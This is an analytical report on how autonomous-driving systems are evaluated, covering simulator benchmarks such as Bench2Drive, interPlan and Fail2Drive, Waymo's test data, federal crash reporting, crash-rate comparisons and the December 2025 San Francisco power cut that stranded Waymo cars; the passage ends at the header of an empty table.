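Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator, is the most common closed-loop benchmark for systems that drive from sensor data. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) describes its 220 routes as about 150 metres long each. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50. The success rate counts only routes completed without an infraction.

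In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether replay results predict closed-loop results. For seven systems, they compared the average distance between the proposed and recorded paths with the driving score in CARLA. The rank correlation was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few systems. UniAD, a well-known camera-based system, had the smallest distance error and the second-lowest driving score.

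NAVSIM, a better replay test, scores the next four seconds of a proposed path on collisions, staying on the road and progress along the route. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight systems. SafeDrive was an exception, with the best collision record in NAVSIM but fifth place in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also report that the scoring rules used for this comparison count slow driving in a separate measure and relax the time limit, which makes their explanation doubtful.

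SparseDriveV2 has the highest driving score in Gerstenecker and colleagues' table of published results, 89.15, but it still failed or committed an infraction on 30% of routes. They also point out that models usually train on the same kinds of scenario that these benchmarks test.

Some published scores also partly reflect steering that the planner did not do. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller can replace a planner's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios it did this in more than half of all frames, correcting the drift that a closed-loop test is supposed to reveal. When the researchers switched this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while that of VAD, a similar system, barely changed (52.37 to 52.49). A dummy that ignored all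 sensors and followed the route at 18 km/h scored 48.57. Ten routes are too few for precise comparisons, but the benchmark is a poor guide to whether these two much-cited systems can drive if a dummy that ignores its sensors scores nearly as well.

### Unfamiliar roads and blocked lanes

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, made an early attempt to have a planner detect unfamiliar scenes. They trained several copies of an imitation planner on one CARLA town. Each copy estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a given path. These estimates tend to differ more in unfamiliar scenes, so their variance can be used to detect such scenes. The system then picks the path whose lowest estimate is highest, so one very low estimate is enough to rule a path out.

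The test scenes had road shapes missing from the training town. On roundabouts, the combined system succeeded in 42% of trials and a comparable single model in 20%. On hills, the rates were 87.5% and 70%. Filos and colleagues also collected 50 scenes that led to crashes for each method. They found that disagreement among the system's copies four seconds before a crash was a useful warning, whereas the single model's own confidence was not. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 56 metres in four seconds, roughly its stopping distance on packed snow. Another version requested expert demonstrations when disagreement passed a threshold, and its success rate rose as it received more of them. Disagreement can miss some errors, because copies trained on the same recordings can learn the same mistake and agree on the wrong path.

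Later tests kept ordinary roads and put obstacles on them. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, started from nuPlan, a collection of real city drives with its own closed-loop simulator. They searched its test set for difficult scenes and found 51 in which the leading planner scored below 60. Most were unsuitable because 20 were simulation errors, 8 involved unrealistically reckless simulated cars, and 13 were basic failures such as getting stuck at a stop line. So they built their own benchmark, interPlan, by adding crashed cars, road works, parked vehicles and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes or by changing the destination to force a lane change. It has 80 scenes, ten for each of eight types. The planners receive exact object positions, as PlanT does.

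The best existing planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92 on common nuPlan scenes and 42 on interPlan. It follows hand-written rules and cannot change lanes, so it could score 92 only because the common scenes rarely require a lane change. At road works, none of the eight existing planners scored above 21. At accident sites, seven scored 0 and the other scored 18.

A car can score 0 on interPlan either by crashing or by stopping in front of an obstacle and staying there, as PDM-Closed did at an accident site. Blocking a lane is a failure for a robotaxi, but it is far less dangerous than hitting a wrecked car. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) adds a new set of rare scenes to interPlan.

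*Fail2Drive*, the benchmark that exposed PlanT's dependence on cones, has 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA scenario and the other an altered version. This isolates the effect of the change. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven trained models three times each. The table shows their success rates.

| Model | Input | Familiar routes (%) | Altered routes (%) |
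|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 |
| Orion (uses a language model) | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 |
| SimLingo (vision-language model) | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 |

The models' success rate fell by 22.8% on average. A rule-based program with exact object positions succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes, so they were solvable.

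The models' scores fell most when the right action was itself unusual. In one scenario, lorries, vans or hay bales block the whole road and the car should stop and wait. TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its path but still planned to drive at full speed, which caused a collision. In another, a wall stands across the road. The four strongest models scored close to 100 on the familiar version and 0 with the wall. Most of the walls had a picture of a road on them, which might explain why camera-only models failed, but TransFuser++ also has lidar. A commercial system that also brakes for any solid cluster of lidar points would probably avoid this crash.

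The four models' combined score (the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate) fell by 7.2% when the right action was familiar and only the cause looked different, such as braking for an animal instead of a pedestrian. It fell by 53.6% when the right action was unusual.

### Waymo's rare scenes and human ratings

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test released by Waymo that uses 4,021 segments of real driving, each up to 20 seconds long and containing a rare or difficult situation. To estimate how rare such scenes are, the researchers ran their automatic filters on about 6.4 million miles of driving logs. The filters selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total.

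Distance from the human driver's path is a poor measure in such scenes, because several responses may be reasonable. Trained raters therefore scored three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10, deducting two points for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path earns

*s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)*

where *s* is the rating of a nearby path and *r* is the model's distance from that path divided by a tolerance, taking the worse of the sideways and lengthwise ratios. At about 40 km/h or faster, the tolerance three seconds ahead is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. If raters gave a path 8 points, a model that stays within the tolerance also gets 8, and one that strays 1.2 metres sideways gets about 5. The final score uses the best match among the three paths and averages the results at three and five seconds.

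Xu and colleagues then raise any score below 4 to 4. In one of their examples, the model turns right where every rated path turns left, and still scores 4. A model that copies a path the raters scored at 1 would also score 4. An average close to 8 can therefore include some plans that would have caused a crash.

The criteria for choosing scenes include uniformed people directing traffic, road closures, flooded roads and emergency vehicles blocking the way, but Xu and colleagues discuss only the models' overall scores, not how they did with a traffic officer or a flooded street. The criteria don't include traffic signals without power. Neither unpowered signals nor hand signals appear in interPlan's eight scene types or in the *Fail2Drive* scenarios that Gerstenecker and colleagues discuss. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore no evidence that a car can handle a city-wide power cut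 or obey an officer who waves it through a red light.

### Do large driving models generalise?

A vision-language model is trained on huge numbers of images and texts, mostly from the web. Developers can then train it further to produce a driving path. Supporters argue that it will handle rare scenes better because its earlier training covered some things that driving data seldom contain, such as fallen scaffolding or a police cordon.

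The 2025 results on Waymo's dataset give this some support. The best model Xu and colleagues describe, a vision-language model called Poutine, scored 7.986, and a small image network scored 7.543. But AutoVLA, another vision-language model, scored only 7.556, lower than two models of a different type, which generate paths by diffusion and scored 7.717 and 7.779. Poutine's developers also used the human-rated score as the reward during training, so part of its lead may come from being trained on this measure.

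Hallgarten and colleagues had earlier combined PDM-Closed with a language model, which chose a manoeuvre from a list, such as overtaking or waiting, and left PDM-Closed to work out the path. With the small Llama-7B, the interPlan score rose from 42 to 53. With GPT-3.5, the score for road works rose from 18 to 52, but the overall score fell to 40, and the car avoided collisions in only 77% of the lane-change scenes, compared with 100% for PDM-Closed alone. Language models that produced the whole path themselves scored between 16 and 22. The language models tested are now old, and newer ones might do better.

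The 2026 results from *Fail2Drive* are mixed. SimLingo lost a larger share of its success rate than any other model that drives from sensor data. Orion lost the smallest share, but its success rate was low to begin with. However, SimLingo was less affected by altered road works. When the researchers removed the main warning sign, its combined score fell from 76 to 56, while TransFuser++'s fell from 33 to 0. Web knowledge may help a model recognise an odd version of a familiar hazard, but these results give little sign that it helps the model choose an action it has rarely practised.

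One objection to these models is that they are slow. Hallgarten and colleagues queried their language model once a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. They let PDM-Closed replan ten times a second between queries, which keeps the car responsive but leaves it committed to the last manoeuvre the language model chose. CARLA benchmarks normally pause the simulated world while the model computes, so they do not penalise slow models.

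These models' explanations can also be false. In one *Fail2Drive* scenario, where a group of pedestrians walks along the car's lane, SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, with collisions in 87% of cases. Its text output often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. In 2024, Hallgarten and colleagues found that their language model's decisions often contradicted its own analysis of the scene. Sometimes the car got stuck because the model kept switching between overtaking and waiting. An engineer investigating a crash therefore cannot rely on such text to explain why the car acted as it did.

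Simulator results may also fail to carry over to the road. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to CARLA, whose images are only roughly realistic, and argue that robustness there is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real streets. It may not even be necessary, since a model trained on millions of real miles could fail on CARLA's artificial images and still recognise real road works without cones. Waymo's dataset avoids the problem by using real camera images, but Xu and colleagues settled for replay because realistic sensor simulation takes too much computing power. HUGSIM, a newer simulator, rebuilds recorded streets in 3D so that the car can leave the original path. However, according to Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, it still scores the path the model proposes, not the one the car drives.

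## Crash statistics from deployed fleets

Crash records come from real streets, so they don't depend on how realistic a simulator is. But a crash count is hard to interpret without the distance driven. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers in fog, for example, requires knowing how many miles each drove in fog. American operators must report their crashes to the federal government, but not their mileage, in fog or any other weather.

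### What operators must report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected crash reports under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi that touches nothing still counts as involved if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision. A crash is reportable only if the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

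Operators have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a tow truck removes a vehicle, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Operators report crashes below that amount only if their vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash.

Operators therefore no longer have to report a crash in which a human driver gently bumps a stopped robotaxi. The previous version required these reports, as the law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Because of this change, crash totals from before and after June 2025 are not comparable. The change should also raise the share of reported crashes in which the robotaxi hit something, even if the cars drive as they did before.

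Operators state on the report form whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), which is the most useful field for studying failures in floods or power cuts. However, they may claim this answer, the software version and the written account of the crash as confidential business information. NHTSA withholds the claimed fields from the public files while it considers the claim, and permanently if it accepts it.

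In May 2026, NHTSA declined requests to collect mileage, near misses and more detailed operational design domain (ODD) categories under its crash-reporting order. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and notes that investigators can ask for such details later. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

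Since 2014, California has required companies testing autonomous vehicles to file a form, OL316, for any crash that causes injury or any amount of damage. In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) used the early forms to calculate a rate of one crash per 42,017 miles for autonomous vehicles, compared with about one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars. The most common crash was a conventional car rear-ending an autonomous one, and in 60% of cases the relative speed was below 10 mph. Human drivers often don't report such minor crashes. By one federal estimate, more than half of all American crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police. This difference in reporting probably explains much of the twelvefold gap in crash rates.

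### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes detailed figures for its rider-only miles, which are miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. The main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million rider-only miles and compares eleven types of crash with a human benchmark built from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. Waymo's largest reduction relative to the benchmark was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes with injuries were also significantly less frequent.

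Waymo's newest release, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million rider-only miles up to the end of June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports each result as both a percentage and a number of crashes avoided, which together give the approximate crash counts. For example, if 55 fewer crashes is a 95% reduction, the benchmark is about 58 crashes and Waymo had about 3. The table does this calculation for four results and adds the range that chance alone would allow, treating the benchmark as exact.

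| Crashes involving | Reduction | Benchmark | Waymo | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 1,026 | 185 | 79–84% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 58 | 3 | 85–99% |
| Injury at an intersection | 96% | 406 | 16 | 94–98% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93% | 92 | 6 or 7 | 84–98% |

Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the reductions, but an error in the benchmark could distort them. Waymo's largest known adjustment assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without it, the benchmark for crashes causing any injury would fall to about 697, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to 73%.

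Some critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this objection. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than drivers of new cars with modern driver assistance. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

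### The insurers' reanalysis

The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American car insurers. They started with 1,692 federal reports covering July 2021 to December 2024. After merging duplicates and dropping events such as scrapes in car parks, they had 736 crashes. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the exposed sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo car.

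Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by then and had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. The table gives Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, so 1 means no difference.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Waymo car hits a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
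| Vehicle hits the Waymo car from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

The cyclist result looks very different from the 86% reduction in cyclist injuries that Waymo claims, but it rests on three crashes. Operators must also report even the lightest contact with a cyclist, which human drivers seldom do.

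Results also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, it was 3% higher, based on two Waymo crashes. Differences in how much Waymo drove in each city have little effect on the overall reduction of 68%, which becomes about 67% when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city.

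The reanalysis is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the operators wrote the crash descriptions. Teoh and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding from these descriptions whether a crash was reportable is subjective. They found that police were involved in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and 16% of the others, which suggests that their judgements were reasonable.

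Injury figures partly reflect how often the cars are empty. Nobody was in the car in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between ADS and human crashes in how often someone is injured. Fewer injuries are still a benefit, but the overall crash rate is a fairer measure of how well the cars drive.

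Jang compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so can include every operator. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a share of driverless crashes less than half their share of human-driven crashes. Single-vehicle crashes were also under-represented, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. A language model sorted the crashes by type from the operators' descriptions with 74% overall accuracy, but Jang found that the model's errors could not explain the single-vehicle result. The evidence on turning crashes is weaker because that category can't be checked directly against the federal data.

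Jang also shows that counting towed vehicles exaggerates how severe robotaxi crashes are. Operators tow a car that cannot resume driving, even if the only damage is to a sensor. Tow trucks removed only the ADS vehicle in 791 crashes, and the other party's vehicle in 159.

None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safer than human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human-driven Uber trips. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' rate, but Cruise's was significantly higher. Each company had driven at most about a million driverless miles. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped driverless operation in October 2023.

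### Twilight, darkness, rain and road works

All these rates average over every condition in which the cars drove, and most of that driving was on dry roads. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) is the best-known attempt to separate conditions. It used 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance, and 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in California. In a matched case-control design like this one, researchers pair each automated vehicle's crash with human drivers' crashes that happened in similar circumstances, then check which remaining features are more common in the automated vehicles' crashes.

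In most matched scenarios, crashes of vehicles with an ADS were less likely than human ones. The exceptions were dawn or dusk, with an odds ratio of 5.25, and turning, with 1.98. It is tempting to read the first figure as "robotaxis crash five times as often at dusk", but the study cannot show that. Leaving the matching aside, the odds ratio for dusk is

*OR = (A₁/A₂) / (H₁/H₂)*

where *A* and *H* count automated and human crashes, 1 stands for dusk and 2 for all other times. Each count is a crash rate multiplied by miles driven. Writing *r* for the automated crash rate divided by the human one, and *m* and *n* for automated and human miles, this becomes

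*OR = (r₁/r₂) × (m₁/m₂) / (n₁/n₂)*

An odds ratio near 5.25 can therefore arise even if automated cars never crash at a higher rate than human drivers. Suppose the two groups have identical crash rates at all times of day, but humans drive 4% of their miles at dawn or dusk and the automated fleet drives 18%. The odds ratio is then about 5.3. Or suppose both drive the same share of their miles at dawn or dusk, and the automated cars crash as often as humans during those hours but 80% less often at other times. The odds ratio is then 5.

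The data also mix Level 2 driver assistance, in which a human remains the driver, with ADS vehicles, some of which carried a test driver. Level 2 crashes are recorded patchily because a manufacturer may not learn of one unless the owner gets in touch, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The crashes involving human-driven cars come from police reports, while the automated ones include minor bumps. The dusk result is a good reason to test cameras in low sun, but it isn't evidence that driverless taxis are more dangerous at dusk. Jang's finding on crashes in which one vehicle crosses another's path seems to contradict the turning result, but it covers a narrower type of crash and only driverless cars.

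In the IIHS data, 26 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened in the dark (41%, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes) and 2 happened on wet roads (3%, compared with 5%). Teoh and colleagues warn against treating these shares as measures of risk, because nobody has published the miles driven in each condition.

Although the mileage driven in the dark is missing, the crash rates can still be roughly compared. For every million miles driven, day and night combined, Waymo had 0.52 crashes in the dark and human drivers had 1.09. Waymo's crash rate in the dark could be higher than the human rate only if the share of its miles driven in the dark were less than half the human share. This is unlikely for a taxi fleet that operates in the evening and at night.

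The same calculation for wet roads gives 0.04 and 0.20. Waymo would have done worse than humans only if wet roads made up less than a fifth as large a share of its driving as of human driving. With just two crashes, chance could raise that threshold to about 70%, so the result for rain is much weaker. Wet roads are also very different from flooded ones. The researchers counted dawn and dusk as daylight, so their figures cannot be used to test Abdel-Aty and Ding's result.

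*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) uses a model trained on California crash reports to identify which factors are associated with more severe crashes. It combines the results with braking data from Chinese driverless taxis and a survey of road users, and lists adverse environments among the main risk factors. This doesn't establish whether crashes are more frequent in adverse conditions, because a factor that makes crashes more severe may not make them more frequent.

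Crash data can miss a known fault in how autonomous vehicles handle construction sites. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix such a fault, yet the federal data contained no Waymo incident in Phoenix related to freeway construction, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

### Storms nobody drives in and failures nobody counts

When an operator withdraws its fleet before a storm, the cars accumulate few storm miles, but this probably explains little of their low crash rate. If severe storms accounted for 1% of human driving and made crashes five times as likely, excluding them would lower the human crash rate by only about 4%, far less than the 68% difference that Teoh and colleagues found. Withdrawal mainly leaves the record with almost no evidence about storms, including those that arrive before the operator reacts.

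Many of the failures that trouble cities involve no collision. An operator need not file a crash report when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or stops at a dark junction during a power cut, unless the car contributes to an impact. If a patient died because the ambulance was delayed, the death would not appear in the crash data. NHTSA relies on complaints and news reports to learn of such events. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the Infobae article that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down such cases. His criticism is fair about blocked roads, but it gives no reason to doubt the reductions in injuries.

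Human drivers also block ambulances, and there is no benchmark for how often. A crash rate per mile treats each crash as a separate event, so it cannot show the risk from a common-cause failure, such as a network outage that stops hundreds of cars in the same hour.

### How many miles would be enough?

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet needs years to produce useful statistics on them. If a fleet's rate of fatal crashes is *λ* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is exp(−*λn*). That chance falls to 5% when *λn* = −ln 0.05, or about 3. After *n* miles without a fatal crash, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

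Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show a rate below that, a fleet with no fatal crash needs

*n = 3 / (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) = 250 million miles*

For a condition that makes up 1% of driving, such as dense fog in some cities, a fleet would have to drive about 25 billion miles to log those 250 million miles in fog. Waymo added 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would need 125 years. A fleet five times as large would need 25 years. If fog makes human driving three times as deadly, a third of the distance would be enough, which is still over 8 billion miles.

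The assumption of no fatal crashes no longer holds for Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was then hit and killed by another car, according to the Tucson.com article. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the crash still counts because human benchmarks also include vehicles that weren't at fault. One fatal crash raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and the 250 million miles to about 395 million.

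The IIHS data offer a closer benchmark, because they count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on surface streets in Waymo's cities. Over 222 billion miles, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in such crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet needs about 136 million miles with no fatal crash, 215 million with one and 286 million with two. Waymo has driven 271 million, which is enough with one fatal crash but not with two, so a single additional crash could change the conclusion. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash up to the end of 2024, and the data behind the Tucson.com article start in June 2025, so neither source covers the several months in between.

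Injury crashes are a more practical measure for rare conditions. Human drivers had 1.49 police-reported injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS data, so about 2 million miles in fog without one would be enough to show a lower rate. If fog made up 1% of a fleet's driving, the fleet would need to drive about 200 million miles to cover that distance in fog. Waymo has passed that total, so it may have enough miles for a useful comparison in some uncommon conditions. Outside researchers cannot make the comparison until Waymo publishes its mileage by weather and light.

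## Power cuts, lost connections and crowds

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars waiting for remote help at the same time. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables or overloads many vehicles together. The rate of ordinary breakdowns does not show how likely this is. Suppose each of 800 cars is stuck for one minute in every thousand, independently of the others. On average, 0.8 cars are then stuck at any moment, and the chance that ten or more are stuck at once is about 1 in 70 million. That calculation does not apply when all the cars depend on the same traffic signals, phone network or remote staff.

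### San Francisco hour by hour

Parts of San Francisco lost power as early as 9 am, according to KQED. Waymo (2026) said the first traffic signals went dark at about noon, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state. The main failure came shortly after 1 pm and affected about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to AP's *Power restored to most in San Francisco after massive outage* (2025). The city blames a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E.

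Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. In some cases the car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it may cross, and waits for an answer. Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. But the city's transport agency, the SFMTA, described an early problem in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It said that the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm and found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and that firefighters had to move the car to make room for other units.

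At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. An hour later, it told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city (*Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, a Chronicle article reprinted by Mass Transit, 2026).

At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed down. Two emergencies followed within the hour:

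- *The ambulance.* Dispatchers sent an ambulance towards Natoma Street and 7th Street at 5:14 pm, and a disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- *The fire engine.* A fire broke out near Grant Avenue in Chinatown, and at 5:32 pm the city sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area. The first crew arrived four minutes later, but a Waymo car that filled the street blocked another unit. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. At 5:46, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the blocked engine.

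Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. This stopped new bookings but did not clear the streets. The city received most of its reports of stuck cars after that, between 6 and 8 pm. Between roughly 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 8:24 pm, Mawakana texted Lurie that all the locations he had reported were clear, and that her teams had cleared them before 7 pm.

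Waymo could probably have paused service sooner. Its incident-response manager, Sam Cooper, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company did not cancel trips immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Service resumed the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

The power cut also increased demand for emergency crews. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with a daily average of 507, partly because people were trapped in lifts. The city therefore had fewer firefighters to spare for moving the cars that were blocking streets.

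### Why the counts give no failure rate

Three days after the power cut, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* stated that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The figure from the March hearing that sounds most comparable is 63, the number of reported cases in which cars stopped in intersections to wait for human commands, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*.

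The county transportation authority, SFCTA, instead says 63 is the number of times someone had to retrieve a car manually. Waymo's filing supports this version. It lists 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 63 retrievals.

Dividing 63 by 7,000 gives 0.9%, and dividing 1,593 by 7,000 gives 23%, but neither is a failure rate. The 63 includes any car that parked safely at the kerb until staff collected it, even if it blocked nobody. It excludes a car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes and then drove across, which is counted in the 7,000. The 1,593 stops can include several by the same car, and Waymo points out that they include waits in ordinary traffic jams and behind other stationary vehicles.

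Calculating a real failure rate would require knowing how many times cars reached a dark signal, how often they asked for help and how long they then stayed stopped. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. In January, its lawyer had argued that even the total number of stops was a trade secret, according to CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026), but Waymo disclosed it three weeks later.

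The city's own count is small but more informative about harm. The SFMTA found 42 separate incidents with a known location between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stuck Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case delaying a vehicle by 41 minutes. The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher, because staff were too busy to record every one. The SFMTA also found at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, while Waymo knew of two.

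### Did the phone network fail?

Sources disagree on whether lost mobile coverage contributed to the stoppages. Waymo attributes them to a backlog of requests in its blog post and its filing to the CPUC, neither of which mentions a lost connection. CBS News reports that 5G service failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* also says the outage knocked out mobile networks, and quotes experts who suspected that this cut off the cars.

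Waymo itself gave some support to the second version. On 22 December, a spokesperson told The San Francisco Standard that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). The blog post a day later left this out.

The timing fits both explanations, because traffic and requests built up towards the evening, and many phone masts run on batteries that last only a few hours after a power cut. Since the cars drove on after more than 96% of the long stops, most of them either had a working connection or got one back. The backlog was therefore probably the main cause, with poor coverage making it worse in places. Waymo could settle the question from its logs, which should record whether each request reached the remote staff late or waited in their queue.

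The remedy depends on whether the cars are waiting for a remote assistant or cannot send a request at all. Hiring more assistants would help only in the first case. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service, and blamed regulators for requiring a 5G connection.

### How many remote staff would be enough?

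A simple formula gives the number of remote assistants needed to answer every request without a queue:

*S = N × r × p × m*

Here *N* is the number of cars driving in the blackout, *r* is the number of dark signals each car meets per minute, *p* is the share of those signals at which it asks for confirmation, and *m* is how many minutes each answer takes. With 800 cars, 0.5 signals a minute and half a minute per answer, handling the requests takes 20 staff if cars ask at 10% of dark signals and 100 if they ask at 50%.

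Only the number of cars comes from data, and it is somewhat high because Waymo's 829 cars were not all in the area at the same time. The other three inputs are assumptions. Waymo told the hearing that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for its whole fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 cars in December, according to Cyprus Mail. With the inputs above, 70 assistants could keep up until the share reached 35%, but only if no car in any other city needed help.

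The rate of one dark signal every two minutes applies only to the busiest period. The 7,000 crossings average about eight per car for the day, which a car would reach in 17 minutes at that rate. If every crossing had needed a half-minute answer, the answers would have taken 58 hours in total, or 50 minutes for each of 70 people. Overload therefore required either a sharp surge in requests or answers that took much longer than half a minute.

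The formula also assumes that cars keep driving and sending requests, whereas a waiting car sends no new ones. This limits the queue. A moving car asks for help every 1/(*rp*) minutes on average and then waits *w* minutes, including the time the answer takes. When all *c* assistants are busy, they answer *c/m* requests a minute. The cars as a group cannot get answers faster than that, so

*N / (1/(rp) + w) = c/m*, which gives *w = Nm/c − 1/(rp)*

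The table applies this to 800 cars that each meet 0.5 dark signals a minute.

| Share of signals at which cars ask | Minutes per answer | Staff needed to avoid a queue | Average wait with 70 staff (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
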